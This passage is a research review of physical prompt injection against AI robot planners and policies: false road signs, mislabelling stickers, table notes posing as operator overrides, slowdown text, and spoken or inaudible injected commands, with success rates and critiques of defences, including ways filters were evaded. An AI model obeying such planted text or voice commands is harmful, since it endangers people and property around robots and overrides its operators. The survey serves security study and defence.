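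GPT-4o's written explanations provide some of that missing evidence. In one case it identified the obstacle, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, and chose to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". It treated the command as evidence that the hazard didn't matter. Two of the three main tasks also relied on false information more than on orders. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the safe roof until a sign labelling the dangerous roof as safe was added, which diverted it in 92% of runs. In CloudTrack, the attack put police lettering on a civilian car.

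The example closest to the stop-sign robot is in an appendix. GPT-4o recommended stopping when a real stop sign was in view, but it recommended turning left after the researchers added a CHAI sign to the scene. The planted text overrode a real stop sign in this one example, though the attacker's command was to turn, not to drive straight on.

Burbano and colleagues suggest three defences but test none of them: filtering text out of the picture or injected commands out of the answer, training the model to ignore commands in the scene, and adapting methods that offer a mathematical guarantee against patches. They point out that filtering would also remove signs the robot should obey. *CertVLA* (2026) offers a guarantee for end-to-end policies that covers any content, including words, within a region of limited size. But if nothing in that region can change the robot's action, the robot would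 also ignore a genuine stop sign that fits inside it.

### Misleading labels in a household

Iranmanesh and Liu tested whether a false label could make a simulated household robot fetch the wrong object. They printed the name of the requested object on a sticker and placed it where the robot would see it before the real object. The robot picked up something other than the requested object, which counted as a successful attack, in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%).

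HomeRobot's original object detector isn't vulnerable to written labels, so the researchers added CLIP to make the final decision about which object was the target. They argue that the modified robot represents other robots that use CLIP, and they separately confirmed the weakness in one that only navigates. The 67.8% result therefore comes from a robot altered to have the weakness and doesn't show how common the weakness is in household robots.

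The 59 episodes came from a set of 1,199. The original robot completed 10 of the 1,199 and failed at the last step, putting the object down, in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded the rest because the robot might have failed without a sticker. Excluding them makes the cause of the failures clearer, but the results don't show how the attack would work in the more difficult scenes. Iranmanesh and Liu describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, though they placed the stickers to be easily visible.

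In 37 of the 40 successes, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three it picked up a knife that stood in front of a sticker, because CLIP had read the word in the background. The simulator doesn't model contact between the gripper and an object, so a real robot might have failed to lift a flat sticker. An attacker who wanted the robot to deliver a particular dangerous object would have had little success, since the robot picked up a knife only three times and nobody had planned for it to.

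The robot stores each object's label in a three-dimensional map and doesn't check it again before acting, so one misreading can affect its behaviour long afterwards. In several episodes it read the sticker, explored for a few seconds, then returned to the stored location and picked up the sticker. If the stop-sign robot kept a similar map, a false sign could cause it to record a junction as clear and rely on that record later.

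### Notes in front of a robot arm

The household attack works only through mislabelling, because CLIP can't follow orders. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested written orders in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a planner to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table was meant to change the plan. An attack succeeded if the planner chose the item and basket specified in the note.

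The study had 5,670 trials, ten for each combination of three models, three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and 21 notes. One note, a harmless greeting, never caused the planner to choose an attacker's outcome. The other 20 fell into four groups. The table gives average success rates in percent over the three commands.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
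|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label for a place or basket | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New sorting rule | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Contradiction of the operator's command | 29.1 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Claim to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| All 20 notes | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

The overall rates depend on the mix of notes and understate what an attacker could achieve by choosing the most effective ones. A note worded as an operator's override succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models, and a plain prohibition on the correct basket succeeded in 67%. A note that presented the correct basket as a safety hazard worked every time under some conditions. This is a problem for any robot that should heed warnings, because an attacker can imitate them.

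Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator only named the basket, but they succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator's command stated the full sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the operator's rule gives the note something to overwrite. Writing "always stop at stop signs" into the prompt may therefore not be enough, although the experiment tested a sorting rule rather than a safety rule.

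They also split each model's success rate into two parts:

P(success) ≈ P(mentions note) × P(complies | mentions note)

GPT-4o mentioned the note 35.1% of the time and complied in 76.7% of those cases, so it did both about 27% of the time. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1%) but complied less often when it did (56.4%). For Qwen, the figures were 24.2% and 20.7%. The researchers treat the mention rate as a measure of whether the model noticed the note, but it only measures what the model wrote. The planner had to name the item and basket before it wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning may be an explanation produced afterwards. A model could also read a note, disregard it and never mention it.

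### What each study counts as success

The rates in the three studies look comparable but measure different things.

| Study | What counts as success | Rate without the attack | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | The planner gives the attacker's chosen answer | 0 to 33% | Mostly still pictures |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | The robot picks up anything except the requested object | 0%, by choice of episodes | A complete simulated robot |
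| Samarakoon and colleagues | The plan has the item and basket the note called for | 0% with a harmless note | Still photographs |

The household study defines success most loosely, but it follows the error through to a physical action in simulation. The robot-arm study requires the attacker's specific outcome, but its test stops at a written plan. Its 27% for GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that notes on a table are less dangerous than stickers in a house. CHAI also requires a specific answer, but it reports the best signs from a search, while Samarakoon and colleagues averaged over 20 notes written by hand, including those that never worked.

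A sign can also be dangerous by slowing a robot's planner, even if the planner doesn't obey it. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for readable text that makes planners reason for much longer. Their strongest text made responses take 6.96 times as long, and printed text made them take up to 4.74 times as long. If a planner normally took one second to respond, a robot that kept moving at the Coco 2's top speed would travel about 40 metres before the slowest response arrived, instead of about 6.

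### What the attacker has to know

CHAI assumes that the attacker knows the planner's system prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that prompts often appear in product documents or leak, and they based their driving and tracking prompts on published ones. But companies can keep their prompts secret, and CHAI uses the prompt to find promising words. In the tracking test, the lettering on the civilian car echoed the description of the car the drone was looking for, so an attacker would have needed to know that description to choose the words.

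This assumption is probably more realistic for a delivery robot, because anyone can guess that it has to choose between going, stopping and turning. But Burbano and colleagues report no test in which the attacker lacked the prompt, so how far the success rate would fall is unknown.

Other studies show that text can work without this knowledge. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know the user's request and can't query the deployed system. They chose phrases in advance and placed them where a model was likely to attend to them. They report success rates across ten models of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies wearable devices, assumes an attacker who knows only the type of scene and looks for text that works across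 the questions people are likely to ask there. Han and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the prompts either. These studies' tasks and goals differ too much from CHAI's for their results to show how well CHAI would do under the same limits.

The ability to query the model may be the more demanding assumption. CHAI tries candidate signs on the target model and keeps the ones that work. That is easy if the robot uses a public model such as GPT-4o, but harder if the company has trained its own. CHAI's transfer tests used new pictures with the same model, so they don't show whether a sign designed for one model would work on another. The robot-arm study suggests that only some would. A note claiming that a calibration update had disabled the correct basket succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini, but only 3% with Qwen.

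### From planners to end-to-end policies

All of the CHAI and robot-arm results come from models that choose a named action or write a plan. Burbano and colleagues call DriveLM an end-to-end driving agent, but in their tests it chose actions such as "stop" or "turn left", so it counts as a planner here. The models in the two studies (GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B) are no longer current.

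Of the two effects, mislabelling is more likely to carry over to end-to-end policies because it arises in the image encoder. Iranmanesh and Liu note that OpenVLA uses SigLIP, an encoder related to CLIP that is also vulnerable to written labels. The misleading labels in *VLA-RISK* made OpenVLA fail more often. Like the attacks by Yan and colleagues, they disrupted the task but did not show that a model would obey the text.

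An end-to-end policy is less likely to follow a written order. The demonstrations it copies seldom show a robot obeying a note on the table, and many policies largely ignore even their real instructions. In a small, informal check in *FlowHijack* (2026), π0 opened a drawer as usual after the researchers added irrelevant words to its instruction. The added words were in the instruction, so the check is weak evidence about words in the picture. None of the studies above placed a readable command in front of an end-to-end policy and measured whether the policy obeyed.

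This may change as developers improve instruction-following. *Heed* (2026) uses rewards to train policies to follow the text in their input, partly so that they can use written notes as memory. Such a policy might also respond more to writing in the scene, particularly if a planner copies that writing into its notes. In a robot that combines a planner with a VLA model, the policy doesn't need to read the sign, because the planner can pass on a written "go" as it would a spoken one.

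## Telling a genuine safety sign from a false one

The simplest defence against false signs is to stop the robot from reading any. Samarakoon and colleagues tried this on their fruit-sorting planners by covering all text in each photograph before the model received it. None of the 20 hostile notes then worked in 5,400 trials. Telling the models to ignore written instructions in the scene was less reliable. It cut the attack success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% with GPT-4o.

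Neither defence reduced performance on the sorting task, because the planners never needed to read anything on the table. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that both defences could impair tasks that depend on labels, such as picking out a medicine. A delivery robot would also be unable to use road signs.

### Two opposite errors

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion. A trust boundary separates inputs that a system may obey, such as its operator's commands, from data that it should only take into account. Signs in a street can be of either kind, but the model receives them all as pixels, with nothing to indicate their source. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three signs that read "turn right". One directs a car around a roadblock, one points to parking and is irrelevant to the journey,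 and one leads off a cliff.

They classify a sign by what happens if the robot follows it. If I is the user's instruction, C is the set of safety constraints and A is the plan that results from following the sign, then the sign is

helpful if A satisfies C

misleading if A fails to satisfy I or fails to satisfy C

These definitions overlap. If a user says "drive forward" and a "road closed" sign stops the car, the plan is safe but defeats the instruction, so the sign fits both definitions. Chang and colleagues clearly mean it to count as helpful. A more practical difficulty is that the robot has to judge the sign before it acts, when it can only predict the consequences.

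The robot can miss a genuine cue or obey a false one. Chang and colleagues call the first error "fail-closed" and the second "fail-open". The name "fail-closed" is confusing because in security it usually describes a system that blocks an action when something goes wrong. In this study it describes a robot that ignores the sign and continues with its instruction, which can end in a collision.

### How the study tested seven models

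The scored tests had a model do two kinds of task: edit photographs on request (250 test cases built from 50 pictures) and plan household actions for a robot (100 test cases from 25 scenes). In the photo-editing tests, the helpful cues were copyright notices and requests not to edit the picture, while the misleading cues asked for something other than what the user wanted. In the robot tests, a helpful cue might warn that a microwave was out of use, while a misleading one might tell the robot to throw a credit card in the bin when the user wanted it on a shelf.

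Chang and colleagues tested seven models as planners: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and DeepSeek-VL-7B. Newer models have since replaced them. Each model wrote a short program for photographs, with commands such as "select" and "replace", and listed actions for the robot, such as "grab", "place" and "open".

The scoring rule compares the model's plan, A′, with the plan the user wanted and the plan the sign called for. In effect, it computes

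Δ = similarity(A′, A_sign) − similarity(A′, A_user)

and counts the sign as successful if Δ is above zero. The researchers measured similarity by how many edits would turn one plan into the other, how much content the plans shared, and how close they were in meaning.

Suppose the user's plan is "grab the card, place it on the shelf" and the sign's plan is "grab the card, place it in the bin". A model that writes the sign's plan matches it completely but shares only one of three distinct actions with the user's plan. On the shared-content measure, Δ is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The rule treats any positive Δ as a success, so a plan only slightly closer to the sign's than to the user's counts the same as one that matches the sign's completely.

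### Models that read signs but don't use them

Most of the models detected over 80% of the text cues that the researchers added to the images, but used them much less often in their plans. GPT-5 followed 3.7% of helpful cues and none of the misleading ones, and the three small open models (Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek) followed at most 5% of either. Only GPT-4o and Gemini used helpful cues often, following 65.0% and 45.3% of them, and they followed 8.0% and 5.5% of misleading ones. Claude followed 9.3% of helpful cues and 11.5% of misleading ones.

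By these figures, Claude was the only model that favoured misleading signs. But Chang and colleagues write that most of the models did, and that the exceptions were GPT-4o and, in image editing, Claude. The figures probably cover only image editing, since the accuracy rates in the same table are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 cases. Results on the robot tasks might explain part of the disagreement, but not why the text and the figures contradict each other about Claude in image editing. Claude's and Gemini's rows may have been swapped in the table. Either way, the study is weak evidence that models generally prefer misleading signs.

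Making signs more noticeable didn't help GPT-4o tell helpful ones from misleading ones. Adding warning words to the text led the model to follow more of the helpful cues (65.0%, up from 55.9% in this test) and more of the misleading ones (18.7%, up from 7.8%). The most effective wording tested for misleading cues succeeded 28.7% of the time, well below the rates that CHAI's optimised signs achieved on other tasks.

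Chang and colleagues also replaced the visible text with computed noise. With full access to Qwen2.5-VL, they adjusted pixels across the whole image to raise the probability of each word in the plan they wanted. This produced the misleading plan in 94.2% of cases, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The same model had followed almost none of the visible signs, so its resistance to visible text did not extend to altered pixels. The noise worked much less often on other models, succeeding in at most 14.2% of cases on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. The researchers note that changing the whole image is more realistic against photo-editing software than against a robot.

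### A defence that separates reading from deciding

Chang and colleagues' defence calls the model three times, each in a different role. A reader lists every piece of text and every symbol in the image without acting on it. A judge compares this list with the user's instruction and decides whether the content is helpful or misleading, using safety norms written for the type of task. A planner then bases its plan on the sign and sets aside the user's instruction if the content is helpful, or ignores the sign if it is misleading.

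The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed misleading (M) and helpful (H) cues.

| Model | No defence, M | No defence, H | Reader only, M | Reader only, H | Full defence, M | Full defence, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 2.4 | 70.7 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
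| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

Adding only the reader made six of the seven models more likely to follow misleading cues, with the largest increase in Gemini. This fits Burbano and colleagues' view that GPT-4o was easier to hijack because it is better at reading. The judge accounts for most of the improvement, but it depends on the reader. Without the reader, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful cues.

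The paper reports that the defence keeps more than 95% of helpful cues and reduces the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The 95% figure holds for the four closed models, but DeepSeek did so badly that the average over all seven models is 87.6%. With GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading cues but also all the helpful ones.

Keeping 95% of genuine cues may still not be enough on a road. If a robot meets 1,000 genuine safety signs for every false one, then at the reported rates it would miss 50 genuine signs and have a 3% chance of being fooled by the false one. Unless false signs are common, missed warnings would be the larger danger.

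The test may also have been easier than telling genuine signs from false ones. In the examples Chang and colleagues give, helpful cues are prohibitions or warnings, and misleading cues tell the model to do something else. A judge could score well just by accepting warnings and rejecting other commands, without checking the scene. It would then accept a false "road closed" notice and reject a genuine "turn right" sign at a roadblock.

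Samarakoon and colleagues found some evidence of this weakness when they asked a model to check its own plan in a second call. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the check cut the attack success rate to 2.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked were notes worded as safety notices.

Another problem arises if someone tapes "go" beside an intact stop sign. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the judge gives a single ruling on the text in the image. If it rules the text misleading because of the "go", the planner might ignore the stop sign too. A judge for a delivery robot would need to rule on each sign separately.

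The physical test used a small robot arm with GPT-4o as its planner. When asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, the undefended planner ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet, while the defended one raised an alert. In a second scene, words in a nearby artwork made the undefended planner refuse a legitimate request, which the defended one completed. In edited street images, an undefended planner made both kinds of error, turning right because of a billboard and driving past a "road closed" sign. The defence corrected both. Each case is a single demonstration, so together they show that the defence can work outside the dataset, but not how often it does.

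### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Chang and colleagues also say that randomised smoothing gives their defence certified robustness against limited noise. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain how to apply this method to models that output text. The system adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer:

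g(x) = argmax_y P[ f(x + z) = y ], with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here x is the image, f is the model, z is the noise and σ is its strength. The answer y could be a named action such as "forward" or "stop". If the most common answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. A small change to the image barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

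With σ at 0.5, the strength that Seferis and colleagues used, and p at 0.9, R is 0.64. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. If the change is spread evenly over a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, a distance of 0.64 allows each value to change by about a fifth of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. Chang and colleagues' noise could change each value by up to 16 levels.

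The guarantee therefore covers very faint noise but not a sticker or a readable false sign. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, so smoothing can certify a wrong answer if the model misreads the original image.

Speed is another obstacle. Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds to run 100 copies on four data-centre processors, and 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. A robot at the Coco 2's top speed would travel about 16 metres in that time. Their experiments measured whether a chat model kept refusing harmful requests, and did not involve a robot.

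The defence did much worse against computed noise than against visible text. When Chang and colleagues attacked Qwen with noise designed for that model, the full defence let 34% to 56% of misleading attacks succeed, compared with the headline figure of 3%. Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, cut the rate to between 3% and 8%. It also removed nearly all the helpful messages hidden in noise, but that loss matters little because real safety signs aren't hidden this way.

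### When the attacker can alter the evidence

Checking a sign against the scene works best when the scene contradicts the sign. Chang and colleagues repeated CHAI's rooftop attack, in which a false sign marked an occupied roof as safe. Their defence detected the people on that roof and chose another one. An attacker who could also hide the people from the model would remove the evidence for rejecting the sign.

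Chang and colleagues argue that their design makes attacks harder because an attacker has to deceive both the reader and the judge. The probability of doing so is

P(both fail) = P(reader fails) × P(judge fails, given that the reader has failed)

If the reader and the judge each fail 30% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 9% of the time. If everything that deceives the reader also deceives the judge, the figure stays at 30%. In this defence, the same model plays both roles, and the judge relies on the reader's list. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a checker that shares a planner's model or information may repeat the planner's mistakes. They recommend that tests of a defence report how independent it is.

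A planner that rejects every suspicious command can still do what an attacker wants if its record of the scene is false. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* by falsifying such records without changing the user's instruction, though the attacks changed the robot's plans more often than its actions.

The stop-sign robot's judge can detect a contradiction when an attacker tapes "go" beside an intact sign, but not when the sign itself is altered so that the reader reports "go". In the second case, the robot would need evidence that the attacker hasn't touched, such as its map.

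Another approach is to limit what a sign may change, whatever it says. Liu and colleagues propose that text in the scene can inform the robot but should never override its authenticated user's goal. Taken literally, this would send the robot down a closed road whenever its user asked. It might work better to let signs restrict the robot but never lift a restriction. The robot would then ignore the taped "go" but still heed "road closed". This rule would not help against the altered stop sign, where the attack removes the restriction itself. It would also let anyone stop the robot with a false warning, and spoken warnings raise the same dilemma.

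### Labels that change the judgement but not the scene

False warnings appear easy to make. Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026), in *SAVeS*, tested whether simple cues could change a model's safety judgement while the hazard stayed the same. Their benchmark has 60 household instructions, each with one safe and one unsafe computer-generated picture. For example, putting the items on a counter into a jar is safe if they are sweets, but dangerous if they are laundry pods and the jar is labelled for children. The researchers told the models to check for risks before writing a plan.

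One test used pictures with an added sticker reading "SAFE" or "DANGER". The table shows the percentage of instructions that four open models refused.

| Model | Unsafe scene, no sticker | Unsafe, "SAFE" | Unsafe, "DANGER" | Safe scene, no sticker | Safe, "SAFE" | Safe, "DANGER" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.0 | 58.3 | 98.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.7 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 91.7 |
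| DeepSeek-VL | 51.7 | 53.3 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |

The "DANGER" sticker made the two Qwen models refuse most safe instructions. The "SAFE" sticker had a much weaker effect, reducing any model's refusals of unsafe instructions by at most 6.7 percentage points, or four scenes out of 60. This is mildly reassuring for the stop-sign robot, since a false "go" resembles the "SAFE" sticker more than the "DANGER" one. But the test used only one design for each sticker, and an attacker could search for a more effective one.

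Colour alone also affected how often the model refused. On an older set of simulated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 73.1% of unsafe instructions when objects were marked with red circles, but only 41.8% when the circles were white. In one scene, with a knife inside a microwave, it detected the knife when the circle was red, but treated a white circle as a harmless annotation and went ahead with the instruction.

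More refusals did not always mean that a model understood the danger. Hinojosa and colleagues separately counted the refusals that named the right hazard. On the older scenes, markers and an instruction to focus on them raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals of unsafe instructions from 26.9% to 61.2%, but refusals that named the right hazard rose only from 9.0% to 10.4%. Its refusals of safe instructions also rose, from 20.9% to 49.3%. GPT-5's improvement was more genuine. Its refusals that named the right hazard rose from 44.8% to 70.1%, and its refusals of safe instructions rose from 10.4% to 17.9%.

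These results seem to conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, whose models mostly ignored the signs. The instruction to look for risks may explain much of the difference, because it prompts the model to search the picture for warnings. The studies also used different models and cues. Both tested text answers to still images, so neither shows how a moving robot would respond.

Hinojosa and colleagues also automated an attack that drew attention away from the object that mattered and towards harmless ones, to see whether models would overlook real hazards. Instead, Qwen3-VL-32B refused 98.3% of unsafe instructions and 96.7% of safe ones on SAVeS. Counting only refusals in unsafe scenes would have made this attack look like an improvement in safety.

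## Spoken commands injected through the microphone or the transcript

Unlike a false sign, which stays in place for an investigator to find later, a false spoken command leaves no trace unless the robot keeps its recordings. The command also travels through the air, a microphone and usually speech-to-text software before it reaches the model, and an attacker can interfere at each step.

### Four points of entry

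| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Audible speech near the robot | A voice or loudspeaker within range of the microphone | People nearby, a check on who is speaking, a filter on the transcript |
| Inaudible signals that the microphone turns into speech | A suitable loudspeaker or laser with a path to the microphone | A filter on the transcript and, on some devices, a search for traces of the original signal |
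| Perturbed audio for a model that hears sound directly | Usually the weights of the model or a close relative, and a way to get the audio into its input | Monitoring of the model's internal activity |
| False text inserted after transcription | Access to the transcription service or the robot's internal messages | A comparison of the text with the recording, or authentication of the messages |

A check that works at one point of entry can fail at another. A passer-by can hear a shouted "go" but not an ultrasonic one, and checking the speaker's voice does not help if the recording is genuine and the attacker has replaced its transcript.

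Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of devices that act on sound, write down the decision that should come between hearing a command and carrying it out:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

The system G uses the sound x and the context c to estimate who spoke (ŝ) and whom they were addressing (d̂). The policy P then determines whether that person may request the action u, and its output â is 1 if the action is permitted and 0 otherwise. Let a* be the output of P for the true speaker and addressee. Security fails when â is 1 and a* is 0.

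The stop-sign robot could make this error because an impostor sounds like its operator, or because a cyclist says "go" to a friend and the robot treats the word as meant for it. A robot that passes every transcript to its model as an instruction skips the decision and in effect sets P to 1 for anyone within earshot. Wang and colleagues found that researchers mostly study impersonation, confusion between speakers and injected instructions separately, and seldom follow an attack from the sound to a physical action.

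### The garbled command in RIPA

*RIPA* followed injected speech further than most studies, although only in simulation. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the instruction and chose which of two zones a wheeled robot should drive to. The attack clips mentioned zone A, the intended destination, and then ordered the robot to zone B. An attack counted as successful if the robot drove towards zone B.

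The study used a speech synthesiser to make one clip of each command and transcribed it once with the base version of Whisper. It then sent the saved transcript to the robot in 30 runs. The table compares the results with those for typed versions of the attacks on the same model.

| How the attack was worded | Word error rate of the transcript (%) | Spoken version obeyed, out of 30 | Typed version obeyed, out of 100 |
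|---|---|---|---|
| An open order to ignore the earlier instruction | 16.7 | 30 | 99 |
| An order posing as a system message | 40.0 | 30 | 93 |
| An order between markers that set off instructions for a chat model | 91.7 | 29 | 61 |

The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the original. At 91.7%, the third transcript seems almost useless, yet the robot obeyed it in all but one run, which failed because the model's reply came too late.

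The error rate exaggerates how much meaning was lost. Whisper had turned the markers into ordinary words, but the transcript still contained the instruction to drop the task and the name of zone B. The measure also appears to count differences in punctuation and capitalization as errors, because the open order had an error rate of 16.7% even though *RIPA* describes its transcript as having only minor punctuation changes.

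The garbled version did better than the typed one, which succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and lost about 15 more to late replies. Removing the markers may have made the order read more like a normal request. In that case, poor transcription would not protect against a command whose key words survive, and the command "go" needs only one word to survive.

The model responded consistently to one transcript across the 30 runs, but this doesn't establish that the attack works reliably through a microphone. The study fixed the transcripts to separate the model's behaviour from transcription errors, so it tested only one synthetic voice and one clip per command, with no distance, traffic noise or second speaker. The command changed only the destination, from one permitted zone to another, and no visible safety cue marked zone B as off limits.

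Other models responded differently to the typed attacks. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n-E4B followed all three in every run. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B never followed the explicit order to ignore the earlier instruction, but always followed the other two. Their safety training may have taught them to reject certain phrases, as *RIPA* suggests, but not to check who is giving the order.

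The study also presents a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, blocks any message that names both zones, and sends other doubtful messages to a second language model to judge. The filter stopped the known attacks, but 58 of 570 trials (10.2%) with reworded attacks succeeded. All 58 came from two wordings, one with a synonym missing from the keyword list and one that broke up the letters. The filter's first stage had passed all of these messages as clean, so they never reached the second model.

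A bare "go" would probably pass such a filter too, since it is a normal order. The rule against naming both zones would also block an operator's command such as "not zone A, zone B". The 20 harmless commands used to check for false alarms each named a single zone, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

### Speech that only the microphone picks up

People nearby would notice a loud command, so some attackers try to make one that only the microphone registers. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound that reaches it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, give the more realistic relation:

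S_out = k₁S_in + k₂S_in² + k₃S_in³ + …

When two high tones reach a microphone together, the squared term adds a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. That tone can be in the range of speech even if both originals are too high for people to hear. An attacker can therefore play an inaudible signal that becomes speech only inside the microphone.

Older versions of this attack usually needed special ultrasonic equipment and delivered short commands, whereas Ling and colleagues played long jailbreak prompts through ordinary loudspeakers. The attacker needs a loudspeaker near the target and a public model for preparing the prompt, but does not need the target's weights.

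Grok-4 answered harmful requests instead of refusing them in 78% of trials at one metre and 76% at four metres. Recorded street noise at 60 decibels left the rate at 76%, and the word error rate was only 2.5%. Much of the success came from the prompt's structured template, without which the rate fell from 78% to 18%.

A false "go" would not need such a template, because nothing in the word itself should trigger a refusal. It would only need to reach the microphone clearly, which this study suggests is feasible at a few metres. However, the study recorded with two phones and a commercial microphone, none of them on a moving robot.

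In a listening test, 32 people tried to tell whether a recording contained the hidden signal. Their accuracy was between 47.5% and 52.5% across five background settings, about the same as guessing. A human supervisor beside the robot would therefore be a poor safeguard.

Software can sometimes detect the attack by comparing the recovered speech with the high-frequency sound that created it. This was possible in principle on one of the phones, but the other phone and the microphone kept the speech and filtered out the high frequencies before any software could examine them. A filter on the transcript might still catch the hidden command, because it is transcribed as ordinary words.

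### Microphone and camera attacks on VLA models

Lu and colleagues tested whether signals aimed at a robot's sensors could disrupt end-to-end policies. They used two microphone attacks. Voice denial-of-service drowns out the operator with inaudible noise, and voice spoofing uses ultrasound or a laser to add words to the operator's command. In the simulator, they represented denial-of-service by replacing the instruction with "None" and spoofing by adding a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still.

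The six camera attacks use light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound. A strong laser can blind the image sensor, and a projector can throw a false image into the scene. Many cameras record each image line by line, so a flickering laser adds coloured stripes to the picture. Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection can also cause stripes, or it can cut successive frames and join them wrongly. Ultrasound can shake the motion sensor used to steady the image, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

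The table shows average success rates, in percent, on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting. The figures in brackets are successes out of ten when a real arm tried to pick up and place a block.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 (5) | 97 (8) | 94 (10) | 86 (10) |
| Voice denial-of-service | 0 (0) | 62 (7) | 18 (0) | 38 (3) |
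| Voice spoofing | 47 (3) | 2 (0) | 78 (9) | 86 (9) |
| Laser blinding | 0 (0) | 48 (0) | 53 (0) | 61 (0) |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 (0) | 45 (0) | 61 (1) | 68 (0) |
| Cut frames | 2 (0) | 66 (0) | 76 (0) | 76 (0) |
| Laser stripes | 6 (0) | 83 (0) | 76 (3) | 78 (0) |
| Projected image | 39 (0) | 93 (1) | 91 (1) | 84 (0) |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46 (0) | 96 (0) | 93 (6) | 84 (0) |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast were each vulnerable mainly to a different microphone attack. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well without an instruction but almost always failed when the attacker added a sentence. π0-fast lost more than half of its successes without an instruction, but the added sentence did not change its average success rate in the simulator.

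Lu and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's failures to how well it follows instructions, citing its language backbone and a component that uses the instruction to adjust how the policy processes the image. But π0 also has a language backbone, and OpenVLA-OFT's results on LIBERO's Object tasks suggest another explanation. On those tasks, it succeeded in 97.6% of trials with no usable instruction and in none with the added sentence. If the policy barely needs language for these tasks, the unfamiliar sentence may have disrupted it regardless of its meaning.

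The success rate doesn't show whether the policy obeyed the injected command, because an arm that stays still as ordered and an arm that moves erratically both count as failures. Testing a harmless sentence of similar length would have helped to distinguish obedience from disruption. The result shows that injected words can stop a policy from completing its task, but it is weak evidence that a policy will carry out an injected order. The evidence is weaker still for a false "go" command, which would have to start a movement, because this attack tried to prevent one.

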